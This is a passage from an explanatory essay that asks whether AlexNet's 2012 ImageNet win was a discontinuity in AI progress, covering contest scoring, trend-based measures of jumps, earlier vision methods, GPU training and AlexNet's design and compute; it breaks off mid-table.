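# AlexNet and later deep learning breakthroughs as evidence on whether AI progress is discontinuous

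## What the ImageNet contest measured and what counts as a discontinuity

AlexNet is an image-recognition program that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it won the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition to sort photographs into categories, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. People who think AI advances in sudden jumps often point to this result. Whether it was a jump depends on the measure, because the gap looks enormous when error rates are compared but much smaller when it is converted into years of progress at the earlier rate.

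### Neural networks, training and GPUs

AlexNet is a neural network, a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between the layers. Its input is the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and its output is a score for each possible category. The multipliers inside the network are called weights or parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million of them (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

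Training sets the network's 60 million weights automatically. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), who compare weights to knobs, describe how it works. Researchers first collect pictures of, say, houses, cars and pets, and label each with what it shows. The network takes in a picture and produces a score for each label. At the start, these scores are close to worthless. A formula measures how far they are from the desired scores, in which the correct label ranks highest, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that distance. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Researchers then test the network on pictures that were not used in training.

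All of this takes a great deal of arithmetic, most of it simple. A GPU, or graphics processor, is a chip that can perform far more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives this as the reason AI developers use GPUs so widely. The multiplications within one layer of a network mostly do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do many of them at the same time. Researchers call the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run the training compute.

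### How the contest worked

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Its organisers drew 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs that online workers had sorted by subject. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules. In 2012 each team received 1,281,167 labelled photographs for training, another 50,000 for checking its progress, and 100,000 unlabelled test photographs. Teams usually had about four months from the release of the data to upload a text file of guesses, which the organisers scored against the correct labels. The organisers published the test labels for the 2010 contest but kept all later ones hidden so that teams could not tune their programs to the test photographs.

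With more than a million photographs, the organisers could not afford to label every object in every picture, so each photograph carried a single label. That made strict marking unfair. If a picture showed a strawberry and an apple and its label was "strawberry", a program that answered "apple" would lose the point for a correct observation. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per picture and counted the answer as right if any of the five matched the label. In symbols,

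top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where N is the number of test pictures and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for picture i matches the label and 1 if it does not. The result is simply the share of pictures for which all five guesses miss. A program that picked five categories at random would have an error of 99.5%, which happens to be what one entry in 2014 scored.

The organisers also tried two other scores. Top-1 error was based only on the program's first choice. Hierarchical error penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three scores ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error. Its drawback is that it penalises a near miss as much as an absurd mistake.

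Sampling luck explains almost none of the differences between leading entries. Russakovsky and colleagues randomly resampled the test images many times and found that AlexNet's official error rate, 16.4% without extra training data, was uncertain by only about ±0.4 percentage points, even at 99.9% confidence. Comparisons between years are less reliable. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. They still regard the yearly scores as comparable because the number of categories and the size of the training set hardly changed. That seems reasonable for a gap of ten percentage points, but less so for a gap of one or two.

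### Measuring a jump in years

One way to put a number on a jump comes from a research group that collects historical evidence on how AI might develop. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lays out the procedure as it stood in December 2019. Take a series of record performances. For each new record, work out how fast the record had been improving up to that point, treating the past as either a straight line or steady percentage growth. Divide the new gain by that rate, which gives the gain in years of ordinary progress. Then subtract the years that actually went by since the previous record:

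discontinuity size = (gain ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years elapsed

In the method's own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. At that rate it would now stand at 610, but a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, it measures how far ahead of schedule an advance came. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in an afternoon, the formula gives zero because the field has only caught up with its trend, though witnesses would call the advance a leap. After two surprising records in a row, the researchers generally accept that a faster trend has begun and judge the next record against it.

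AI Impacts ignores discontinuities of under ten years, calls those of ten to a hundred years moderate, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. If the earlier data points are few or scattered, a new point may land far from the fitted line even though there was never good reason to trust the line. A researcher therefore judges case by case whether the new point clearly breaks an established trend, and the discontinuity counts as robust only if it does. The method needs at least two earlier points to establish a trend, and the 2012 ImageNet contest had exactly two.

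The estimated size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the curve used to project past progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s. The ship came about 400 years early if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if they were expected to follow a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential.

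Choosing a scale is equally awkward for error rates, because equal steps are not equally hard. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. A raw error rate also cannot fall below zero. The winning ImageNet error fell 2.4 points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that pace, even a perfect score in 2012 would have represented 10.75 years of progress, or 9.75 after subtracting the year that passed, so no result could have crossed the ten-year threshold. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the error counts the same, an error just under 10% would have crossed it. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the actual result at three to six years depending on the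 scale, which is below the threshold.

### Four events that go by the name of breakthrough

A discontinuity measured in years describes a jump in a score, but people who call AlexNet a breakthrough often mean something else. They may mean that progress became permanently faster, that researchers replaced one method with another, or that people changed their minds about neural networks and began to fund them. Any of these can happen without the others.

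Suppose that programs for transcribing old parish registers misread 60% of words in one year and 50% five years later, an improvement of 2 percentage points a year. If that trend continued, the error rate would be 48% the next year.

- **A jump alone.** An archive supplies much sharper scans, and the same programs misread 26% of words. That is 12 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 11 years. Afterwards the error goes back to falling by 2 points a year.
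- **A change of slope alone.** The error starts to fall by 4 points a year. The first result, 46%, is a single year ahead of schedule and nobody notices. Ten years on, the error is 10% where the old trend would have given 30%.
- **A change of method alone.** A team throws out the old program, writes a new one on different principles, and scores 48%.
- **A change of belief alone.** The old program scores 48%, as expected, but a minister sees it demonstrated and triples the budget.

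There are similar cases among real technologies. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment for syphilis, but American deaths from the disease show no discontinuity of ten years or more. Breech-loading rifles, which are loaded from the rear of the barrel, changed how guns worked but did not bring a jump in rate of fire, apparently because other guns could already shoot about as fast. The land speed record is closer to a pure change of slope. It had been rising by about 1.8 miles per hour a year, and soon after the first jet-propelled car it was rising by 164 miles per hour a year. The first jet car itself was not a discontinuity on any trend AI Impacts fitted.

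A change of slope is also harder to catch as it happens than a jump, which can stand out in a single result. Detecting a new slope takes several results after the change, and more if the data are poor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) generates artificial test scores in which AI capabilities suddenly begin to improve faster, then divides the slope after a given date by the slope before it. An acceleration counts as detected once that ratio passes a set threshold. Raising the noise in the scores from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

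A smooth curve also doesn't prove that methods stayed the same, because it can depend on breakthroughs that aren't visible in it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models recent progress as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the later training that taught such models to reason step by step. On this account, a steady exponential may come from a series of separate inventions, each arriving in time to replace one whose gains are slowing, and it would end if the inventions stopped.

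Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures quoted by Hernandez and Brown. They think this spending was probably important in sustaining the pace of improvement in methods. If so, an event that had little effect on the trend at the time could still have changed its slope some years later by persuading people to invest.

### Compute-equivalent gain

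Measuring a change of method across different tests requires a common unit, because points of accuracy on a mathematics exam do not convert into points on a translation task. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use training compute as that unit. They compare the score of a model trained the old way, using an amount of compute C, with the higher score reached by applying the improvement and keeping C the same. They then estimate C′, the compute the old way would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so if the old way needs five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5.

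Another way to measure compute-equivalent gain is to hold the score fixed and calculate how much compute the new method saves. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that by 2019 a network could reach AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the compute AlexNet had needed. At that accuracy, seven years of better methods had a compute-equivalent gain of 44.

A gain of this kind is always specific to a task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training behind InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI adjusted using human ratings, improved instruction following by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but gave no improvement on many standard language tests. They worked from published results and ran no experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds, and they do not put much confidence in any single one.

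The gain can also depend on how much compute one starts with. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, a student and a large company save the same proportion of compute. If f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent. A method might then save half the compute in a small experiment (f = 2) and 95% in a very large one (f = 20), so the small experiment would badly understate the gain at large scale.

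Such gains can be converted roughly into years using the growth rate of compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about fourteen months of growth, and a single new method would need a gain of more than a millionfold to equal ten years. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is therefore much harder to meet in a field that moves this fast than it was for steamships, and a method could fall well short of it and still be the largest improvement its users had ever seen.

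## Before 2012: labelled images, GPU training and hand-designed features

By the summer of 2012, the ImageNet contest had run twice, and no team had entered a deep neural network. Anyone predicting that autumn's result had to rely on the contest's photographs, the programs that had won before, and neural networks' scores on smaller images and speech recognition.

### How Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet

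Li began the project after joining Princeton University as an assistant professor in January 2007. For an earlier collection, Caltech 101, she had checked about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories herself. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the plan for a larger collection grew out of an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky, for example, is classed as a working dog, a dog, a carnivore and a mammal.

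Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) filled ImageNet's categories by entering each category's synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand pictures per search, so they also added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

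People had to sort the images for ImageNet by hand. Fei-Fei Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay, cut the time to about two years. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) puts the workforce at about 50,000 people in 167 countries.

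Each worker saw a definition and a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that matched. People disagree more about Burmese cats than about cats, so the number of votes per picture varied. At least ten workers judged a sample from each category, and the researchers used their answers to calculate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. When other people rechecked a random selection of categories, they found 99.7% of the labels correct.

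The 2009 version of ImageNet held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and the collection later passed 14 million in 21,841. The field's standard benchmark was PASCAL VOC, an older yearly contest that had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. The first ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. An earlier collection, TinyImages, had 80 million pictures, but they were only 32 pixels square and came straight from search engines. Deng and his co-authors thought perhaps 10 to 25% of the pictures in a typical TinyImages category were clean examples.

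Many colleagues thought the project was misguided. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Most researchers in the field were working on better algorithms and doubted that existing ones would gain much from so many pictures. Some asked why anyone would attempt thousands of categories when programs could not yet recognise one object well. The 2009 conference accepted the ImageNet paper but gave it a poster instead of a talk.

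### How the winning programs worked

The doubts were reasonable given the methods then in use, because the leading entries of 2010 and 2011 worked in three stages and labelled photographs could improve only the last. A team from Xerox Research Centre Europe, which came second in 2010 and won in 2011, used this approach.

**Local descriptors.** The program cuts a photograph into many small overlapping patches and describes each one with a short list of numbers. The most common recipe, SIFT, divides each patch into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. The resulting 128 numbers hardly change if the light gets brighter or the object moves slightly. Researchers call such descriptions hand-designed features because a person wrote the recipe.

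**Encoding.** Photographs differ in how many patches they yield, but the last stage needs a list of fixed length. Xerox used a Fisher vector. The method first sorts patches from many photographs into K groups of similar ones, without using any labels. For a new photograph it then measures how the patches differ, on average, from the centre of each group:

g_k = (1 / (N√w_k)) Σᵢ γᵢ(k) (xᵢ − μ_k) / σ_k

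Here xᵢ is the description of patch i, N is the number of patches, μ_k and σ_k are the average and spread of group k, w_k is the share of all patches in group k, and γᵢ(k) is the probability that patch i belongs to group k. If one group collects patches with strong vertical edges, a picture of a picket fence will have many such patches, and g_k captures how the fence's edges differ from typical ones. A similar formula captures how their spread differs. With 256 groups and descriptions shortened to 64 numbers, the result has 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 numbers. Storing that many for each of 1.2 million photographs would take around 160 gigabytes, which helps explain why the Xerox team compressed its vectors.

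For each category, a **linear classifier** multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The five categories with the highest totals become its five guesses. A training method called a support vector machine picks the weights that best separate one category's photographs from all the others.

In this example the classifier would have about 33 million weights, more than half as many as AlexNet, but they would all be in a single layer that takes a fixed description of the image as input. If SIFT discards a detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, the classifier can't recover it, however many labelled images it is trained on.

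The 2010 winner, from the electronics company NEC, also used SIFT and support vector machines, with different encodings, and had a top-5 error of 28.2%. Xerox won in 2011 with 25.8%. Li found this 2.4-point gain discouraging, and she writes in her memoir that she began to wonder whether the bet on ImageNet had failed. Xerox's own error had fallen faster, by 7.8 points from 33.6% in 2010. An observer at the time had no strong reason to think that hand-designed features had reached their limit.

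### Convolutional networks move to graphics chips

The main alternative was the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across the whole image. Training on labelled images adjusts every layer, including the filters that serve the same purpose as SIFT's hand-designed features. Yann LeCun had built such networks at Bell Labs, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to read cheques. But they did poorly on larger and more complex images, and researchers lacked the computing power to train bigger networks.

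GPUs were an obvious way to speed up training, but they were hard to program. Until 2007, programmers had to rewrite any calculation as a series of drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), by Dan Cireşan's group at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard still got convolutional networks running on a GPU in 2006. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, they turned the work of each convolutional layer into one multiplication of two large matrices. Their GPU version ran about four times as fast as a version on an ordinary processor.

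CUDA, a programming platform that the chip company Nvidia announced in late 2006, made this kind of work much easier. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported speed-ups of up to 70 times for a network with 100 million weights, though their network was not convolutional and it learned without labels. In *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke sped up convolutional training about a hundredfold and noted that this opened the way to using high-resolution images.

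The Swiss group took GPU training furthest. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained convolutional networks 10 to 60 times faster on GPUs than on an ordinary processor. For their largest networks, one pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. This speed let them try many designs, and they found that deeper networks did better. Some of their GPUs were GTX 580s, the same model Krizhevsky later used to train AlexNet.

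A year later, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained several networks for each task and averaged their outputs. The table compares four of the paper's tests with the ImageNet contest.

| Test | Image size (pixels) | Categories | Training images | Best error by others | Their error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 29 × 29 | 10 | 60,000 | 0.39% | 0.23% |
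| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 18.50% | 11.21% |
| German traffic signs | 48 × 48 | 43 | 26,640 | 1.69% | 0.54% |
| Handwritten Chinese characters | 48 × 48 | 3,755 | 938,679 | 10.01% | 6.5% |
| ImageNet contest, 2012 | about 400 × 350 on average | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 25.8% (top-5, 2011) | not entered |

On the traffic signs, people made about twice as many errors as the networks. The Chinese characters are the closest precedent for ImageNet in scale, with nearly as many training images and almost four times as many categories. The group estimated that training on them without GPUs would have taken more than a year. But each picture showed one centred character on a plain background. ImageNet photographs averaged about 60 times as many pixels and could show their subjects from any angle, partly hidden or in a crowd.

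Between May 2011 and September 2012 the group's networks won four image-analysis contests that a researcher who followed only ImageNet would have missed.

### Speech recognition and Google's network

Deep networks were also making large gains outside vision. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recognition network, and the results impressed him so much that he told an audience of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards. Two years later Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft put a deep network into a system for transcribing telephone conversations. The share of words it got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third. That is not far below the roughly 40% by which AlexNet later beat its nearest rival. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recall that by 2012 many of the major speech groups were developing such networks, and some of the networks were already running on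 Android phones.

The most conspicuous vision result came from Google, and it made deep learning seem to need a huge amount of hardware. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines, using 16,000 processor cores in total and no GPUs. The training data were 10 million unlabelled still frames from YouTube, each 200 pixels square. The network learned by compressing each picture and trying to reconstruct it, and one of its units came to respond mainly to faces. That unit alone could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time.

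The team then took a network prepared in this way and trained it on labelled ImageNet pictures. On the full collection of about 22,000 categories, its first guess was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. These figures cannot be compared with results from the contest, which used 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses per picture.

The 70% gain over the earlier record was measured against a fairly weak result. The gain was smaller on an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, where Google's network scored 19.2% and the best earlier result, from two members of the Xerox team, was 16.7%. When Le and colleagues skipped the training on unlabelled pictures, the network scored 16.1%, below the Xerox result.

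### Who was first

Convolutional networks had been applied to object recognition before AlexNet, so Li and Krishna's statement that AlexNet's team was the first to do this is wrong if taken literally. Cireşan and colleagues were using one to classify photographs of cats, planes and trucks in January 2011, and they cite work from 2004 that used such networks on pictures of toys. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Cireşan's co-author, has long argued that the breakthrough came from their Swiss group's networks, since these were deep and convolutional, ran on GPUs and were winning image contests more than a year before AlexNet. AlexNet's designers described the group's 2011 network as somewhat similar to their own.

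The Swiss group had predecessors too, including Chellapilla's team in 2006. The AlexNet team's strongest claim to being first is narrower, and is for a demonstration more than an invention. They trained a large convolutional network on the ImageNet contest's photographs and showed that it beat hand-designed features by a wide margin.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Most of AlexNet's major components were available by early 2011. Researchers could download the photographs, buy the graphics cards and read how to train convolutional networks on those cards. Cireşan and colleagues had written that these networks seemed to be the best image recognisers that learn from examples, provided there was a large enough labelled dataset. ImageNet was the obvious candidate. An important exception was dropout, a way of keeping large networks from memorising their training pictures, which Hinton's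 group introduced in 2012.

Hinton, at least, expected a result like AlexNet's. In 2011 he asked colleagues what it would take to convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a prominent sceptic, suggested testing them on PASCAL VOC. Hinton objected that it was too small, and Malik proposed ImageNet instead.

There were also sensible reasons for doubt. CIFAR-10 was the Swiss group's closest test to ImageNet, and their networks got 11% of its pictures wrong even with only ten categories. About 15% of those errors came from confusing cats and dogs, and the 2012 contest would include 120 breeds of dog. Google's experiment seemed to show that labelled photographs alone were not enough to beat the best hand-designed features, even with 16,000 processor cores. A careful reader might have concluded that success would also take a lot of unlabelled data, or a much larger budget.

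The teams' choices support the same conclusion, since nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, although the competition was open to such entries. Access to GPUs was not the obstacle for every team, since the University of Amsterdam used one to train its 2011 entry for locating objects, but that entry was a support vector machine working on SIFT features. Someone who knew both fields in mid-2012 could reasonably have expected neural networks to overtake hand-designed features on ImageNet within a few years. But the published results did not justify a confident prediction that this would happen that autumn, and by ten percentage points.

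The ImageNet contest's scores reflect only the best method that someone entered. Convolutional networks had been improving on other tests since before it began, so when one appeared in the contest in 2012, several years of progress showed up in the scores as a single jump.

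## The 2012 result: how AlexNet worked and what GPUs and data contributed

AlexNet, the program behind the 2012 jump, is a convolutional network with eight layers of weights. Its designers trained it on two graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each when new, then entered it in the competition as SuperVision. Every team received the same labelled photographs, and at least one rival had used a GPU the year before, so hardware and data alone cannot explain the result.

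### From photograph to five guesses

Given a photograph of a leopard, the program shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels long, crops out the central square, subtracts the training set's average from each pixel, and takes a patch of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the network's input is 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, with 363 weights. Each filter moves across the image four pixels at a time, stopping at 55 × 55 positions. At each position, the program multiplies the 363 values under the filter by the corresponding weights and adds up the results. If the weights are positive on the filter's left half and negative on its right half, the total is large wherever a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, as at the edge of one of the leopard's spots. Nobody specified which patterns the filters should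 detect, but after training some picked out edges at particular angles and others blobs of colour.

The layer has about 35,000 weights because it uses the same ones at every position. With separate weights for each position, it would have had 105 million.

A step called pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a filter's outputs. This shrinks the grid to 27 × 27 and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the leopard within the frame.

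Each of layers two to five applies filters to the previous layer's outputs, so it can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), identified the parts of photographs that produced the strongest responses in a slightly modified AlexNet. They found corners in the second layer, mesh patterns and text in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

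The last three layers are fully connected, which means that each unit has a weight for every output of the layer before. The eighth layer produces a score zᵢ for each of the 1,000 categories, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The program's guesses are the five most probable categories. For a leopard photograph in Krizhevsky and colleagues' paper, the only alternatives it rated plausible were other kinds of cat.

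The table shows the size of each layer, calculated from the filter sizes in the paper.

| Layer | Filters or units | Weights | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 | 105 million |
| 2, convolutional | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 | 224 million |
| 3, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 | 150 million |
| 4, convolutional | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 | 112 million |
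| 5, convolutional | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 | 75 million |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 units | 37.7 million | 38 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 units | 16.8 million | 17 million |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 units | 4.1 million | 4 million |

The first five layers, which are convolutional, do about 92% of the multiplications, so they created most of the need for fast hardware. They hold only about 4% of the weights. Most of the risk of memorising the training images came from the last three layers, because they hold the other 96%.

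A GTX 580 card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of each layer's filters on each of two cards. To save time, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers used outputs only from their own card, so they had 48 or 192 input channels instead of 96 or 384. Because of the split, the first-layer filters on one card came out largely colourless in every training run, while those on the other mostly responded to particular colours.

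### ReLU, dropout and altered copies

Each layer needs a non-linear step after its sums, since a stack of purely linear layers can do no more than a single one. Earlier networks commonly used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Training changes a weight in proportion to the slope of this function, which is nearly zero where the curve levels off. The slope is 1 at an input of 0 but about 0.01 at an input of 3, so the weights behind that unit change about a hundred times more slowly at 3. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), whose slope is 1 for every positive input.

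In a test on small photographs from CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times as fast as the same network with tanh. If AlexNet benefited as much, training it with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five or six days, but this is a rough estimate because the speed-up varied between networks. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, later compared ReLU and tanh on ImageNet, using a smaller network based on AlexNet and images 128 pixels wide. After the same amount of training, the network's top prediction was correct 47.1% of the time with ReLU and 40.1% with tanh.

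ReLU made large networks quicker to train, but a large network can also overfit, meaning it memorises its training pictures instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Each label, chosen from 1,000, carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to constrain 60 million weights. AlexNet used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

During training, dropout sets each output in the sixth and seventh layers to zero with probability one half, choosing again at random each time the network processes a picture. A unit then reduces the error only if its output is useful alongside many different combinations of other units. During testing, the network keeps all the units and halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

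Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training pictures. The program cut a random 224 × 224 patch from each 256 × 256 picture and flipped half of the patches left to right. With 32 × 32 possible positions and two orientations, each picture had 2,048 versions. Shifting or flipping a picture doesn't change what it shows, so the label stayed correct and nobody had to label the extra pictures. The team also randomly varied the colour and strength of the light. An ordinary processor prepared the altered pictures while the GPUs trained on the previous batch, so augmentation added no training time. The team reports that without the patches, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

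### What each part added

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of their design choices one at a time, mostly on the 2010 contest's pictures, whose test labels were public.

| Design choice | Cut in top-1 error (points) | Cut in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |
| Two GPUs, compared with about half as many filters on one | 1.7 | 1.2 |
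| Averaging the predictions for ten patches of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Normalisation, which scales down an output when neighbouring filters also respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random colour changes | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling neighbourhoods | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The one-GPU network kept its full final convolutional layer, which made it more than half the size of AlexNet, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit of the second GPU. The smallest gain in the table, from overlapping pooling, did not hold up well. Mishkin and colleagues got better results with non-overlapping pooling (48.4% accuracy against 47.1%), apparently because their non-overlapping version left a larger grid for the next layer.

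None of these gains comes close to the ten-point gap between AlexNet and the runner-up, but removing one part at a time can hide how much the parts matter together. Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt AlexNet, matched its published error to within 0.1 points, and then retrained it with layers missing. The full network's top-5 error was 18.1%, which rose to 22.1% without layers three and four and to 22.4% without layers six and seven. If the two effects added up, removing all four layers would have raised the error to about 26%, but it rose to 50.1%. The network could apparently compensate for losing either pair of layers but not both.

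The AlexNet paper gives no figure for dropout's effect on accuracy. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012) had already reported one for an earlier Toronto network trained on a single GTX 580. On images from the 2010 contest, that network's top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. With the same images and graphics card, the network therefore needed dropout to beat the best hand-designed system, which had an error of 45.7%.

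The 6.2 points measure the combined effect of dropout and two large fully connected layers, which the version without dropout omitted because they overfitted badly. The paper also showed, about three months before AlexNet's result, that a neural network could beat hand-designed features on ImageNet. Its margin was 3.3 points of top-1 error, compared with the 8.2 points AlexNet later achieved on the same pictures.

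### How much the graphics cards contributed

With 724 million multiplications and about as many additions, one picture's trip through the network takes about 1.45 billion operations. (Another common count is 1.43 billion.) Training on a picture takes three times as many, because the program also works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight affects the error and to pass the error on to the layer before. The team went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, so

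training compute ≈ 1.45 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use the same figure.

This can be checked against the hardware. A GTX 580 could in theory perform 1.58 trillion operations a second, so two of them could perform 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in five days or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ in six. Training AlexNet therefore used 29 to 34% of the cards' theoretical capacity. Erdil and Besiroglu assume 30% for models whose efficiency is unknown, so the two methods agree well.

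Estimates of how long AlexNet would have taken to train on an ordinary processor (CPU) vary widely. Training took five and a half days on two GPUs, or about 11 GPU-days. Cireşan's group in Switzerland had found that GPUs ran their convolutional networks 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU, and at that ratio AlexNet would have taken 110 to 660 days on one CPU. Krizhevsky measured a factor of about 140 on an older card, using a network with one convolutional layer. At that ratio, training would have taken about four years, but he suspected that the gap would shrink if Intel wrote optimised code for its own chips.

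Even 110 days is nearly all of the four months that teams usually had for the contest. In that time two GPUs could complete about 20 training runs. The number of runs mattered because nobody could calculate the best design in advance. Hinton and colleagues chose their earlier ImageNet network by comparing many alternatives, and the final contest entry combined seven trained networks.

A team without GPUs could have trained a smaller network. A version of AlexNet with a quarter as many filters and units in each layer would need roughly a tenth of the arithmetic, which a CPU running well-written code could have done in about as many days. When Mishkin and colleagues made their network that narrow, its top-1 accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.6%. Larger images and larger fully connected layers added about nine points to their full-width network. With the same gain, the narrow network would have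 reached only about 35%, far below the 54.3% that the best hand-designed system had reached on the 2010 images, so a university team without GPUs would probably have lost.

A large company such as Google could plausibly have trained AlexNet without GPUs. In 2012, Google trained another network on 1,000 machines for three days. That is 3,000 machine-days, about twice what AlexNet would have needed on ordinary processors even by Krizhevsky's pessimistic ratio, which leaves some room for the time lost when work is spread over many machines.

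The network that Le and colleagues built at Google did much worse than AlexNet. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, its first guess was right 19.2% of the time, compared with 32.6% for a version of AlexNet with one extra layer. The best hand-designed system had reached 21.9% by October 2012. The teams divided the pictures into training and test halves differently, but this has little effect on the scores.

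The two networks differed in several ways, so the gap has no single cause. Google's network did not share filter weights across positions, which is partly why it had a billion weights. Le and colleagues defended this choice as closer to biology and more flexible, but it meant the network had to learn what an edge or an eye looks like separately for each part of the frame. Their result shows that enormous computing power and millions of labelled pictures were not enough without a suitable design.

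### Extra pictures and averaged networks

The contest entry also used labelled pictures from outside the contest. The team first trained two of the seven networks on all of ImageNet as of autumn 2011, which had 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories, and then trained them further on the contest's 1,000 categories. The final entry averaged the predictions of all seven networks.

| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
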